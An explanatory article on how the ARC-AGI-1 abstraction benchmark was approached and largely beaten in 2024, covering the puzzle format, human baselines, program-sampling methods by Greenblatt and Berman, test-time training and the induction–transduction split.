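# How ARC-AGI-1 was beaten in 2024: o3, test-time training and what the scores showed

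## ARC-AGI-1 and why deep learning failed it, 2019–2023

ARC-AGI-1 is a set of 1,000 grid puzzles for testing whether a computer system can work out a new rule from a few examples. François Chollet, then a researcher at Google and the creator of the deep-learning library Keras, published it in 2019 as the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC. Every puzzle has its own rule, and people recruited over the internet solve most of the puzzles they try. Deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data, made almost no progress on the puzzles for years, even as it produced chatbots and programs that write code. Scores then rose quickly, and in December 2024 an OpenAI model called o3 passed 75%. Reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer, have since nearly saturated the benchmark, according to *PotARCin* (2026).

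### The puzzle format

Each puzzle, or task, gives the solver a few demonstration pairs, usually about three. Each pair consists of an input grid and the output grid that the puzzle's rule produces from it. The solver then gets a test input and has to supply the output. Grids range from a single cell to 30 by 30, and every cell has one of ten colours. The output can be larger or smaller than the input, so the solver also has to work out its dimensions. An output with even one wrong cell earns no credit. Chollet's original rules allowed three attempts at each test input, but the standard is now two.

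Blind guessing is hopeless under these rules because a 30-by-30 grid in ten colours can take 10^900 forms (Bober-Irizar and Banerjee, 2024, *Neural networks for abstraction and reasoning*), and only one of them earns credit.

Public task 0ca9ddb6 shows how a solution goes. Here is its first demonstration pair with one digit for the colour of each cell, taken from geometor's *005 • History*, a log of one language model's work on the task:

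```
Input        Output
000000000    000000000
000000000    000000000
000000000    040400000
002000000    002000000
000000000    040400000
000000000    000000700
000000100    000007170
000000000    000000700
000000000    000000000
```

The digit 0 stands for the background, 1 for blue, 2 for red, 4 for yellow and 7 for orange. The red cell has gained four yellow neighbours at its corners, and the blue cell four orange neighbours along its sides. One pair leaves plenty of rules open. Perhaps whichever cell sits higher gets the yellow corners, whatever its colour. The second pair kills that idea: it has two red cells and two blue ones scattered about the grid, and every red cell gets corners and every blue cell gets sides. It also has a light-blue cell (8) that gets nothing. In the third pair a magenta cell (6) gets nothing either. So the rule is to copy the grid, put yellow at the corners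 of each red cell and orange along the sides of each blue cell, and leave the rest alone. Applied to the test input, it gives this:

```
Test input   Answer
000000000    000000000
000000000    000000700
000000100    040407170
002000000    002000700
000000000    040400000
000008000    000008000
000000000    000000404
060000020    060000020
000000000    000000404
```

A person does most of this by looking. A language model is usually given only the digits, row after row, in its prompt. This separates cells that are close together in the grid. The yellow cells around a red one form an X on the page, but in the text they are spread over a run of 21 digits. The model handles text as tokens, which are short pieces such as a word fragment or a number. It gets its general abilities from pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next token across a huge body of text. Developers can then fine-tune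 it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples of a particular task. It answers by sampling each new token from a set of probabilities, so two runs on the same puzzle can produce different grids.

There are two broad ways to get from the demonstration pairs to the answer. Induction means finding an explicit rule or program, such as the one just given for the red and blue cells, and running it on the test input. Transduction means predicting the output grid directly, without writing down a rule. With induction, a solver can check its program by running it on the demonstration inputs and comparing the results with the known outputs. Passing this check doesn't prove the program is right, because a program that simply stores the three demonstration outputs would also pass, yet fail on the test input. Transduction produces no program to check, though it can succeed where a rule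 is easy to follow but awkward to state.

### What Chollet set out to measure

Most tests of AI measure skill at some particular thing, such as chess or translation. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, argued that this tells us little about intelligence, because developers can buy skill. They can write the necessary knowledge into the system by hand, or they can train it on enough examples, and in either case the system may have no ability to pick up anything else. He proposed to define intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. Without its weights for how much each task and each level of skill matters, his formula comes to this:

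> intelligence = the average, over a range of tasks, of generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

Priors are the relevant information the system has before it starts on a task, and experience is the relevant information it takes in while learning. Generalisation difficulty is the share of the solution that the training examples don't supply. Chollet defined these using algorithmic information theory, which measures information by the length of the shortest program that produces it. Nobody can compute those lengths in practice, so the formula works as a guide to building tests. By this definition, if two systems reach the same skill on the same task, but one needed three examples and the other three million, the first is more intelligent.

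An ARC-AGI-1 score, however, is a count of solved tasks, with no division by priors and experience. Chollet instead tried to control for both by designing the test to keep them roughly constant across test-takers.

Chollet took the priors from Core Knowledge, a theory by the developmental psychologists Elizabeth Spelke and Katherine Kinzler about the assumptions people are born with. These fall into four groups: cohesive, persistent objects; agents that act towards goals; small numbers, with counting and comparison; and elementary geometry, such as distance, symmetry and containment. The puzzles are supposed to require nothing else. Task 0ca9ddb6 fits that description fairly well, since a solver has to see a lone coloured cell as an object and tell corners from sides, and knowledge gained from reading wouldn't help. It is harder to say whether all 1,000 tasks keep so strictly to Core Knowledge,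 because Chollet made them by hand and there is no independent test of what a puzzle presupposes.

Chollet limited how much a solver's experience could help by making the evaluation tasks novel. None of them can be solved with a transformation learned on the training tasks, so a solver has to infer each task's rule from its demonstration pairs.

Chollet therefore expected deep learning to do badly on ARC-AGI-1. He argued that a deep network handles a new case by relating it to cases from its training, as when a network trained on photographs of cats recognises a cat it has never seen. He called this local generalisation. ARC-AGI-1 requires broad generalisation, which means handling situations that neither the system nor its developer foresaw. The training data contains nothing similar to a new rule, and three demonstration pairs are far too few to train a network from scratch. Chollet wrote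 that he knew of no existing machine-learning technique, including deep learning, that could approach the benchmark. He thought program synthesis, an automated search for a program that fits the examples, was more promising. He also acknowledged that the puzzles might have shortcuts that require no intelligence.

He later extended the complaint to large language models. In the *ARC-AGI-1 & ARC-AGI-2 Guide*, published by ARC Prize, which now runs the benchmark's contests, he objects that such models are "basically frozen at inference time". Their weights, the numbers that training adjusts, stay fixed while they answer. This claim is narrower than saying that neural networks cannot abstract. A network could still succeed if its weights were updated while it worked on a puzzle, or if it did much more computation before answering. Nearly all the progress of 2024 came from these two approaches.

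### The four sets and the 85% threshold

The 1,000 tasks fall into four sets:

| Set | Tasks | Who has access | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public training | 400 | Everyone | Developing and training solvers |
| Public evaluation | 400 | Everyone | Checking a solver on harder tasks |
| Semi-private | 100 | The organisers, and the commercial models they test | Scoring commercial models |
| Private | 100 | The organisers only | Ranking contest entries |

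Contestants never see the private tasks. They submit code, and the organisers run it on a machine with no internet connection. This rules out models available only through a company's servers, because testing them means sending the company the puzzles, which may then no longer be secret. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-1* dates the semi-private set, which is used to test such models despite that risk, to mid-2024. Scores from 2023 and earlier therefore come either from the private set, under contest conditions, or from the public sets, whose answers have been online since 2019 and may have been in a language model's pretraining text.

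ARC Prize offered a grand prize in its 2024 contest to the first team to score 85% on the private set. People have taken that threshold to represent human performance, which is hard to determine.

### Human scores

Two people tried the private tasks early on and scored 97% and 98%, but two testers give little evidence about people in general. In *H-ARC*, LeGris, Vong and colleagues (2024) ran a far larger trial with 1,729 workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. Most workers got five tasks each, drawn at random from either the public training set or the public evaluation set. On average, ten to twelve people worked on each task. They had three attempts at each task and no time limit, and learned after each attempt whether it was right. They earned $10, plus $1 if they solved one randomly chosen task and described the solution in words.

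People's average success rate after three attempts was 76.2% on the training tasks and 64.2% on the evaluation tasks. Today's rules give machines two attempts, so the fair comparison is with the human rate after two, which was 72.6% on the training tasks and 60.2% on the evaluation tasks. One in six workers solved none of the evaluation tasks.

These averages are uncertain, partly because a quarter of the people assigned to evaluation tasks dropped out before the end. The three-attempt average would be 55.9% if they had failed every task they skipped and 68.9% if they had solved them all. Higher pay for correct answers might also have changed the average, and LeGris and colleagues describe it as the typical performance of an internet worker paid the going rate. An earlier estimate, from 40 of the training tasks, was 83.8%.

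Yet 790 of the 800 tasks were solved by at least one of the roughly ten people who tried each, so people can almost certainly solve the puzzles. The human level on ARC-AGI-1 is therefore near 60% for the average crowd worker on the public evaluation tasks, and close to 100% if a task counts as solved when anyone in a small group solves it. The 85% threshold lies between the two. Anyone who claims that a machine has matched humans needs to specify which humans and which task set, because the two testers who scored 97% and 98% worked on different puzzles from the crowd.

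### The record from 2020 to 2023

The first contest ran in 2020 on Kaggle, a website for machine-learning competitions. Johan Sokrates Wind, who competes as Icecuber, won it by solving 20% of the private tasks with a program that used no machine learning. Wind wrote 142 functions by hand, each making one kind of change to a grid. For every task, the program applied functions to the input grids, then applied more functions to the results, and stored all the intermediate grids. It then looked for the combination of stored pieces that came closest to reproducing the demonstration outputs, and applied the same steps to the test input. This is induction by brute force. With 142 functions there are about 2.9 million chains of three and about 400 million chains of four, so searching for rules that take many steps quickly becomes impractical unless the program discards most chains early.

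*First Steps of an Approach to the ARC Challenge* (Ferré, 2021) quotes the winner, Wind, as saying, "Unfortunately, I don't feel like my solution itself brings us closer to AGI." (AGI is artificial general intelligence, a system as versatile as a human being.) By Chollet's definition, Wind was right, because the solution's skill came from priors that a person had written into it.

Still, it was much better than any deep-learning result. No deep-learning entry in the 2020 contest scored above 1%. GPT-3, the language model OpenAI released that year, scored 0% when researchers prompted it directly with the puzzles. One contestant had some success with machine learning by restricting it to puzzles whose answer is a piece cropped from the input. Bober-Irizar and Banerjee report that a decision-tree classifier trained to find the edges of the crop solved 7% of the private tasks.

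They also describe three ways a program search can fail. The right program may not be expressible with the available functions, it may be too deep in the search for the computer to reach, or the search may find a program that fits every demonstration pair but gets the test input wrong. Adding functions fixes the first problem but worsens the other two, because there are more chains to try and more programs that fit by accident. People seem to have a sense of which rules are worth trying, which Wind's program lacked. Bober-Irizar and Banerjee tried to supply one by adapting DreamCoder, a system in which a neural network learns to suggest promising functions to the search. With the network on, the system solved 24 more tasks, a bigger gain than it got from trying five times as many programs without the network. Their best run solved 70 of the 400 training tasks and 18 of the 400 evaluation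 tasks, still well behind Wind's hand-written solver.

Language models were slowly getting better at the puzzles. Bober-Irizar and Banerjee tested eight of them on the public tasks, presented as text, and allowed three guesses, rotating or transposing the grids between guesses. Meta's LLaMA solved 13 training tasks with 7 billion parameters (adjustable weights) and 37 with 65 billion. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, solved 85 training tasks and 32 evaluation tasks, or 21% and 8%. On its first guess, it solved 15 of the 400 evaluation tasks, just under 4%. ARC Prize's guide similarly puts direct prompting of models like GPT-4 at under 5%, and fine-tuning on millions of synthetic tasks (ARC-like puzzles generated by programs) at around 10%.

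Those low scores have more than one possible explanation. Chollet's was that a frozen network cannot adapt to a new rule. Xu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs and the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus*, found evidence for a more mundane one, that GPT-4 often couldn't make out the objects. They tested it on 50 of the easiest tasks, all of which a search program with only 15 functions had already solved, and it solved at most 13. When GPT-4 was simply shown the examples, it solved 5 tasks with the grids written as digits without separators, and 12 with colour words and commas. It also did significantly worse when puzzles with horizontal objects were rotated by 90 degrees. The rule was the same, but the objects, which had stayed in one piece when the rows became text, were now split across many lines. The log of task 0ca9ddb6 shows a small example of the same problem. The model listed the coordinates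 of the yellow cells correctly but described them as horizontally and vertically adjacent to the red one, when they touch it only at the corners.

To test whether perception was the whole problem, Xu and colleagues also used an outside program to pick out the objects and described them to GPT-4 in words. Its score rose from 13 of the 50 tasks to 23. This large gain means the early scores understate what the models could do with rules. But GPT-4 still failed 27 very easy puzzles with the objects spelled out for it. Both explanations seem partly right, and we can't tell from the low scores alone how much each contributed.

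In the same experiments, GPT-4 solved 13 tasks from the plain grids but gave correct reasoning for only three. For the other ten, its stated rule was wrong or missing. Scoring only the output grid does not distinguish between these cases.

By the end of 2023 the best score on the private set was 33%, a gain of 13 points in over three years. Part of that time went into ensembles, which combine earlier public solvers so that one can solve tasks another misses. There was some reason to expect this to help, since GPT-4 and the DreamCoder system solved similar numbers of training tasks but had only 37% of them in common. Deep learning was also beginning to succeed by about this time. One contestant, Jack Cole, had reached 34% with a language model that he kept training on each puzzle's demonstration pairs.

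### Flaws in the benchmark

The strongest evidence against ARC-AGI-1 as a test of general intelligence comes from its first contest, in 2020. The best entry, Wind's, solved about 20% of the private tasks, but 49% were solved by at least one entry. No deep-learning entry scored above 1%, so most of those answers must have come from hand-written functions and search. The 49% figure overstates what anyone could have achieved in 2020, because a team with all the entries would still have had to choose among their conflicting answers. But it shows that close to half of the private tasks could be solved by methods that even their inventors did not regard as steps towards general intelligence. A score in the forties could in principle reflect nothing more than those methods. Together, the 2024 entries solved 81%.

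The same 100 private tasks also decided the contests of 2020, 2022, 2023 and 2024, and over those years the organisers reported about 10,000 scores back to entrants. Entrants never saw the tasks, but they could learn about them from their scores. If a contestant added a function for completing symmetrical patterns and the total went up by one, the hidden set probably contained a puzzle of that sort. Over thousands of submissions, solvers can become tuned to these 100 tasks rather than to the general ability they are meant to measure. How much this happened is unknown.

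A hundred tasks is a small sample. A solver that could solve 33% of all puzzles of this kind would score between about 24% and 42% on most fresh sets of 100, so gaps of three or four points between contest entries meant very little.

The sets also differ in difficulty. In a trial by LeGris and colleagues, people scored 12 percentage points lower on the public evaluation tasks than on the training tasks. The researchers could not explain the gap. The evaluation grids are larger, but grid size did not predict which evaluation tasks people got wrong. No comparable human trial exists for the private set, and the organisers had never matched its difficulty to that of the public evaluation set, as they did for the 2025 successor, ARC-AGI-2. A solver that scores 50% on one set may therefore be no better than one that scores 40% on another, and much of the 2024 work reports results on the public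 sets.

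## Language models that write candidate programs, 2024

Wind's 2020 solver could only combine hand-written functions, and it tried the combinations more or less blindly. A language model that writes code can get round both limits because it can express any rule in an ordinary programming language and tends to write plausible programs. In June 2024 Ryan Greenblatt, an engineer at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, applied this idea on a large scale. *Getting 50% (SoTA) on ARC-AGI with GPT-4o* (Greenblatt, 2024) describes the method, in which GPT-4o wrote about 8,000 Python programs for each puzzle and Greenblatt kept those that reproduced the demonstration pairs. GPT-4o was then OpenAI's newest model and accepted images as well as text.

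### Greenblatt's method, step by step

The first problem was that GPT-4o could not read the colours from a picture of a grid larger than 12 by 12, and did so poorly even at 8 by 8. Greenblatt therefore gave it each grid both as a picture and as text in several forms. One form labelled every cell with a spreadsheet coordinate. Another listed the cells of each colour, grouped into connected shapes. When the input and output had the same size, he also listed the cells that had changed. For the first pair of task 0ca9ddb6, such a list would show B3, D3, B5 and D5 changing from background to yellow, and G6, F7, H7 and G8 changing from background to orange. That list and the position of the red cell, C4, are enough to work out that yellow goes on the four cells diagonal to it.

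The full prompt was about 30,000 tokens long. Most of it was worked examples in which Greenblatt had written out by hand how to get from the grids to a rule and from the rule to code. One set of examples covered puzzles that keep the grid size, and another covered puzzles that change it. GPT-4o had to reason in the same way about the new puzzle and then write a Python program. Greenblatt sampled 5,120 programs per puzzle, using four versions of the prompt.

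A computer then checked every program against the demonstration pairs. If fewer than 32 passed, Greenblatt picked 12 failed programs whose outputs had come closest, with a slight preference for variety, and showed GPT-4o each program's output next to the correct output. GPT-4o wrote 3,040 revised programs in all, 384 of them from the most promising candidate and fewer from each one after that.

The last step was a vote among the programs that passed the check. Each ran on the test input, and the three most common output grids became the three guesses. If these programs gave fewer than three different grids, outputs from programs that had nearly passed filled the remaining places, with more weight for the closer ones. Greenblatt threw out any answer identical to the test input. Many puzzles leave most cells unchanged, so a program that does nothing can appear to have nearly passed.

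These are the scores for successive versions on 100 public evaluation tasks, with three guesses:

| Version | Programs per task | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Earliest prompt | 1,024 | 25% |
| Best prompt | 1,024 | 30% |
| Best prompt | 2,048 | 34% |
| All four prompts | 5,120 | 37% |
| All four prompts, plus revision | 8,160 | 50% |

Revising programs contributed disproportionately to the score. Greenblatt estimated that without revision, the best prompt would have needed 100,000 new programs to reach 50%. GPT-4o often made small coding mistakes, such as being off by one cell, and fixing a small mistake in a program with the right idea is much easier than writing a new program.

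### Why an exact check matters

Suppose that GPT-4o writes a correct program for some puzzle with probability p each time it tries, and that the tries are independent. All k tries fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance of at least one success is

> 1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model's chance of writing a correct program is p = 0.001 per sample, 100 samples give a 9.5% chance of at least one correct program. With 8,000 samples, that chance rises to 99.97%, and on average eight of the programs are correct.

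Those eight correct programs can be separated from most of the 7,992 wrong ones by running each program on the demonstration pairs. This takes only a moment per program, and nearly all the wrong ones fail. Greenblatt asked for programs because a directly predicted output grid can't be tested this way. The solver in *Combining Induction and Transduction for Abstract Reasoning* (Li et al., 2024) also used this test to decide when to predict the grid directly, which it did if no program passed.

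Checking a program against the demonstrations shows whether it fits them, but not whether it will solve the test input. *Program Synthesis using Inductive Logic Programming for the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus* (2024) describes a program that builds its output by shifting an object a fixed number of times. It is right on every demonstration grid, but would stop too soon on a longer test grid. More sampling doesn't remove this problem. If each try has probability q of producing a wrong program that fits the demonstrations, the chance of getting at least one in k tries is 1 − (1 − q)^k, which also approaches 1 as k grows.

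Voting helps here because correct programs all produce the same test output, however they are written, while programs that fit the examples by accident can be wrong in different ways and split their votes. It fails when the model is more likely to produce one particular wrong rule than the right one. Nguyen and Trinh (2026), in *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics*, still warn of this problem on the harder 2025 benchmark.

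### The 50% headline and the verified scores

Greenblatt's 50% came from a random 100 of the 400 public evaluation tasks, so it has a standard error of about 5 points. With the standard two guesses, the method scored 48%. On 100 tasks from the easier training set, it scored 72%, or 70% with two guesses.

The "SoTA" (state of the art) claim in the post's title did not hold up well. Greenblatt had compared 50% on public tasks with the 34% that Jack Cole's team had scored on the private set. Readers soon pointed out that Cole's system scored 52% or more on the public tasks. Greenblatt agreed and wrote that he would not have claimed a record if he had known.

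ARC Prize then ran the method itself, as one of the first entries on a new leaderboard for systems that use commercial models. ARC Prize's *Introducing the ARC-AGI Public Leaderboard* gives these results alongside the winner of the 2020 contest and GPT-4o with a plain prompt:

| Solver | Public evaluation | Semi-private |
|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt's method | 42% | 43% |
| Wind's 2020 solver | 39% | 17% |
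| GPT-4o alone | 9% | 5% |

The semi-private score matters more because GPT-4o had very probably been trained on the published answers to the public tasks. If the 42% had come from memorized answers, the score should have dropped sharply on puzzles that had never been published, but it didn't. Wind's solver scored 22 points lower on the semi-private tasks, either because it had become tuned to the public ones or because the semi-private ones are harder. In either case, Greenblatt's method looks better because its score held steady.

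### What more sampling would buy

Before revision, each doubling of the number of programs added about 3 percentage points. According to the formula, a solver with k samples mostly solves the puzzles for which p is greater than about 1/k. Doubling k halves that threshold, which would produce this steady gain if each halving brought another 3% of the puzzles within reach. But each gain of 3 points requires twice as many additional programs as the last.

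Knoop and Chollet (2024), in *How to Beat ARC-AGI by Combining Deep Learning and Program Synthesis*, extrapolated this trend to the grand-prize threshold of 85%. (Mike Knoop, a co-founder of the software company Zapier, set up ARC Prize with Chollet.) They report that the 43% run used 2,048 programs per task, and estimate that 85% would take more than 100 million. This is roughly consistent with the trend. At 3 points per doubling, going from 43% to 85% takes 14 doublings, or 34 million programs, and at 2.7 points per doubling it takes 100 million. Because such a small change in the slope triples the answer, only the order of magnitude is meaningful. Greenblatt put the average response at about 600 tokens, so 100 million programs would come to about 60 billion tokens for a single puzzle.

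Knoop concluded that a large enough data centre could do this, but that it wouldn't amount to general intelligence, since a person looks at a puzzle, thinks of a couple of possible rules and checks those. The estimate assumes that the model stays the same, but a model ten times as likely to write the right program needs about a tenth of the samples. Greenblatt expected better models to improve the results, and gave a 60% chance that his method would beat typical crowd workers if the next generation of models had much better vision.

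### Berman's evolutionary version

Jeremy Berman, a startup founder, adopted the check and the revision step and made revision the centre of his method. In *How I came in first on ARC-AGI-Pub using Sonnet 3.5* (2024), he describes the method as evolution. Programs that do well on the demonstration pairs become parents, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from the AI company Anthropic, writes their offspring.

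The process starts with up to 250 programs. Each program's score is the number of demonstration pairs it solves completely, with ties broken by the number of correct cells in the other pairs. If any program solves every pair, the search stops. Otherwise the ten best go back to Claude with their mistakes marked, and Claude writes ten new versions of each. Two smaller generations follow. At the end, the two best programs supply the two guesses.

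This kind of selection can get stuck. Berman describes a puzzle with three pairs in which 30 programs solve the first two and only one solves the third. Keeping the ten best would discard the only program that solves the third pair. So Berman ran a parallel track that gave Claude several parent programs at once, including the best solvers of each pair. The whole procedure used at most 500 programs and 31 prompts per puzzle.

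Berman's system scored 53.6% on the semi-private set, according to ARC Prize's *2024 Progress on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), and 58.5% on the public evaluation set. Its semi-private score was about 10 points above Greenblatt's, with roughly a quarter as many programs. The gain may not be due to evolution alone, because Berman also used a better model. His model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 14% on the semi-private set by itself, compared with 5% for Greenblatt's, GPT-4o.

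Berman ran one experiment that compared evolution with plain sampling. On 60 training tasks, with 200 calls to Claude per task, four generations of 50 programs solved 45 tasks and a single generation of 200 solved 42. A difference of three tasks could easily be chance. Of the 45 solutions, 19 came from the later generations, but this is weak evidence for evolution because plain sampling solved nearly as many tasks with the same number of calls. Berman's record lasted two weeks, until o3-preview, the version of OpenAI's o3 tested that December, beat it easily.

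### Does the model or the search deserve the credit?

Chollet had argued that a model with frozen weights cannot adapt to a new puzzle. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, published in June 2024 shortly before Greenblatt's post, *Francois Chollet — Why the biggest AI models can't solve simple puzzles* (2024), he called ordinary use of a language model "static inference" and said that the model fetches a stored program and applies it. Greenblatt answered that, given his result, the following three claims cannot all be true:

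1. Scoring around 50% on ARC-AGI-1 takes at least a little learning on each puzzle.
2. Picking out the best of some 6,000 programs does not count as learning.
3. Language models never learn anything while they are answering.

If reaching this score required learning, and choosing among candidate programs wasn't learning, then GPT-4o must have done some. Greenblatt therefore rejected the claim that language models never learn while responding to a prompt. He thinks they learn from the examples in the prompt, though much less well than people do.

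The weak point is the claim that scoring 50% requires learning. Wind's solver learned only which of its stored functions fitted each puzzle, yet it scored 39% on the public evaluation tasks. Greenblatt acknowledged the worry but replied that it applies much less to his approach. That seems right, because Wind's functions were made for these grids, while GPT-4o wrote programs in Python, a general-purpose language. But the argument then depends on how few programs GPT-4o needed rather than on its score. A random sample of 6,000 Python programs would almost never contain the right rule, so GPT-4o must have used the demonstration pairs in its prompt to narrow the search.

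Chollet can accept that and still call it retrieval, because he compares a prompt to a database query, and a query's result also depends on how it is written. In October 2024 he cited as evidence the Caesar cipher, which shifts every letter by a fixed number of places. He said models could solve it for shifts that are common online but failed on unusual ones. In his view, Greenblatt's system worked because it combined a language model with program search, an approach he called neurosymbolic and had already been recommending. A commenter on Greenblatt's post objected that if any use of a Python interpreter counts as neurosymbolic, the claim that such methods are necessary means little. Another pointed out that the claim could still be disproved if a language model scored highly by writing out the answer grids itself. In June 2024 commercial models were far from doing this when simply prompted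 with the puzzles. Cole's system came closer, since it predicted the grids directly, but it also retrained its model on each puzzle.

In *On the "ARC-AGI" $1 Million Reasoning Challenge* (2024), Melanie Mitchell, a researcher on analogy and abstraction, doubted that the method did any abstraction at all. She compared it to a chess computer that searches through huge numbers of moves, where a good player grasps the position. The better one is at abstraction, she wrote, the less one has to search. By that measure, the number of programs matters as much as the score. On Redwood Research's blog, a sceptical reader wanted to see the method work with fewer than 500 programs, and Greenblatt replied that an updated version solved 36% of the public evaluation tasks with about 256. He admitted that people consider fewer possibilities but thought the difference was one of degree.

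Readers also asked how much of the work was Greenblatt's own. "Certainly some credit goes to me and some to GPT4o," he wrote. His scores allow a rough division of the credit. At 1,024 programs, the improved prompts and grid descriptions added 5 points, and the final revision step, which Greenblatt designed and GPT-4o carried out, added 13. The search greatly improved GPT-4o's results, but it would have found nothing with a program generator that couldn't infer anything about the puzzles' rules.

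In later work with the same kind of method, scores depended heavily on the model. *Beating ARC-AGI-2 with Code Evolution* (2026), from the AI company Imbue, reports that evolving programs doubled or tripled the scores of cheap models on the harder 2025 benchmark. The best score was 34% with a model whose weights are public and 95% with Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

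## Test-time training in ARC Prize 2024

The main 2024 contest banned internet access, which ruled out solvers like Greenblatt's and Berman's. Entries ran on one Nvidia P100, a graphics processor from 2016 with 16 gigabytes of memory. They had 12 hours for the 100 private puzzles, or about seven minutes each, so only small language models were practical. The contest received 17,789 submissions from 1,430 teams (ARC Prize, 2024). The two teams that passed 50% both used test-time training, meaning they trained their model further on the demonstration pairs of the puzzles it was about to solve.

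Researchers had already used test-time training to adapt image classifiers to unfamiliar kinds of pictures. Jack Cole's team, MindsAI, brought it to ARC-AGI-1. By updating the model's weights at test time, the method avoids the frozen weights that Chollet had objected to. MindsAI did not release its code in 2024, but Akyürek, Damani and colleagues at MIT published a study that year, *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning*, which tested each part of the method separately.

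### How the method handles one puzzle

Akyürek and colleagues started with Meta's Llama 3 models, in sizes from 1 to 8 billion parameters. Without fine-tuning, the model solved none of the 80 public evaluation puzzles they used for development, so they first fine-tuned it on about 600,000 ARC-like tasks. Small programs generated these tasks, and each program could produce any number of input and output grids that follow a single rule. Some of the programs came from RE-ARC, a collection by Michael Hodel, a member of MindsAI, who wrote one for each of the 400 public training tasks. GPT-4 and GPT-4o wrote another 6,426 programs. These varied in quality, and the researchers could not find a simple rule themselves for some of the resulting tasks. This fine-tuning happens once, before the model sees any test puzzle.

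A new puzzle's test output is unknown, but its demonstration outputs are given, so any demonstration pair can serve as a practice question. Task 0ca9ddb6, with the red and blue cells, has three pairs. If the third is held out, the model has to predict its output from the first two. A practice question can be harder than the real one. Here, the third pair contains a magenta cell, and neither of the others shows what happens to magenta.

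Each of the three pairs takes a turn as the practice question, and the other two can appear in either order, which gives six examples. (With K pairs there are K × (K − 1)! = K! of them.) The researchers then transform the grids. Their list has 20 transformations, including rotations, flips, shifts of up to four cells, enlargements and mirror images attached to the original. Counting the untransformed version as well, a three-pair puzzle gives

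> 3 held-out pairs × 2 orders × 21 versions = 126 training examples

The researchers also create examples by shuffling the colours. Ten colours can be rearranged in about 3.6 million ways, but the researchers use at most 250 examples per puzzle.

With the colours swapped, red cells get yellow corners in one practice example, and green cells might get grey ones in the next. The model therefore cannot do well by memorising that red goes with yellow. It has to read the colours from the demonstrations each time, but its weights can learn the pattern that stays the same, in which one colour gets corners and another gets sides.

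Training adjusts the weights θ to reduce this loss, summed over all the practice examples:

> L(θ) = −log p(y_test | x₁, y₁, …, xₙ, yₙ, x_test) − Σ log p(y_k | x₁, y₁, …, x_{k−1}, y_{k−1}, x_k), with k running from 2 to n

Here x and y are input and output grids, n is the number of demonstrations left after one pair is held out, and p is the probability that the model gives to an output grid. The first term is small when the model gives a high probability to the held-out output. The sum is small when the model gives high probabilities to the demonstration outputs, each predicted from the pairs before it. The sum omits the first output because nobody could infer the rule before seeing an example. For a three-pair puzzle, n is 2 and the sum has one term, for the second output.

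Changing all 8 billion weights for every puzzle would be slow, so the researchers used low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. It keeps each large weight matrix W fixed and adds a correction, the product of two thin matrices B and A, so the model computes with W + BA (up to a constant factor). If W has 4,096 rows and columns and the thin matrices have a width, or rank, of 128, training adjusts about 1 million numbers for that matrix instead of 17 million. For each puzzle, the researchers started from the same fine-tuned model and trained a separate correction with two passes through that puzzle's practice examples.

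The adapted model then answers the real question several times, with the puzzle rotated, flipped or transposed and different demonstration pairs left out. It always writes the most probable next token. A script returns each predicted grid to the original orientation and counts votes in two rounds. The three most common grids under each transformation advance to the second round, and the two most common grids there become the two guesses. A solver that predicts grids directly has no program to test on the demonstration pairs, so it relies on agreement between versions instead.

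### What each part contributed

Akyürek and colleagues switched off one part at a time, using the 1-billion-parameter model and their 80 development puzzles:

| Version | Puzzles solved, out of 80 |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only, no test-time training | 5 |
| Full method | 29 |
| Without transformations | 13 |
| Training on single pairs, with no demonstrations in the prompt | 18 |
| One weight correction shared by all puzzles | 22 |
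| No loss on the demonstration outputs | 26 |

The paper gives the 5 and the 29 as percentages, but it also describes a drop of 16 puzzles as a 55% drop. The 55% figure is correct only if the full method solved 29 puzzles, or 36%. The gain is about sixfold either way.

Training on single pairs means showing the model only an input and its output, so it has to store the puzzle's rule in its weights. This solved 11 fewer puzzles than the full method, so much of the benefit comes from practice at reading the puzzle's demonstrations. Sharing one correction across all puzzles also did worse, probably because the puzzles look alike on the page but their rules require different changes to the weights. The variant in the last line of the table differs from the full method by only three puzzles, which could be chance.

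The sixfold gain came from the smallest model. On all 400 public evaluation tasks, the 8-billion-parameter model's score rose from 18.3% to 47.1%, about two and a half times as high. The researchers also chose the learning rate and the number of passes using the 80 development puzzles, which may have slightly inflated the results on those puzzles.

### Programs and direct predictions solve different puzzles

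*Combining Induction and Transduction for Abstract Reasoning*, from a group centred on Cornell, won the contest's first prize for papers. Li and colleagues trained two copies of the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model on the same synthetic tasks. One copy learned to write a Python program for each puzzle (induction) and the other to write out the answer grid (transduction). The two copies had similar overall scores, but each mostly solved puzzles that the other did not.

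Any two networks will differ somewhat by chance, so the researchers retrained both kinds many times from different random starting points. The program-writing networks tended to solve the same puzzles, as did the grid-predicting networks, but the puzzles solved by one kind were not correlated with those solved by the other. Writing programs worked better for counting and combining several steps, while direct prediction worked better for perceptual judgements, such as whether a shape is more horizontal or vertical.

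Both kinds of model differed from people in which puzzles were hard for them. Li and colleagues sorted the public evaluation tasks into five groups by how many people had solved them. The models outscored people on the hardest group but scored lower on the easiest. The combined system's 56.75% is close to the average person's 60.2%, but much of its score comes from different puzzles.

The synthetic tasks were generated from 100 handwritten programs, later 160, which the researchers call seeds. Each seed contains a description of a rule in words, a function that applies the rule to a grid, and a function that produces random input grids suited to the rule. A language model writes new descriptions by combining existing ones, then writes code for each, with the most similar seeds as examples. Running the code produces the grids, which made the scheme practical because language models are poor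 at writing exact grids themselves. The 160 seeds yielded 200,000 tasks, a set called ARC-Heavy. The group's earlier synthetic data and 100,000 examples from RE-ARC brought the total to 400,000.

Training on 400,000 tasks seems to defeat the purpose of a test of learning from a few examples. Li and colleagues argue that their real training data is the 160 seeds and that the rest is computation done in advance. This fairly describes the human effort. But GPT-4 wrote many of the new rules, and its own training was enormous, so the solver's experience in Chollet's sense is much larger than 160 puzzles. Adding seeds soon stopped helping, while adding synthetic tasks from the same seeds continued to raise the score.

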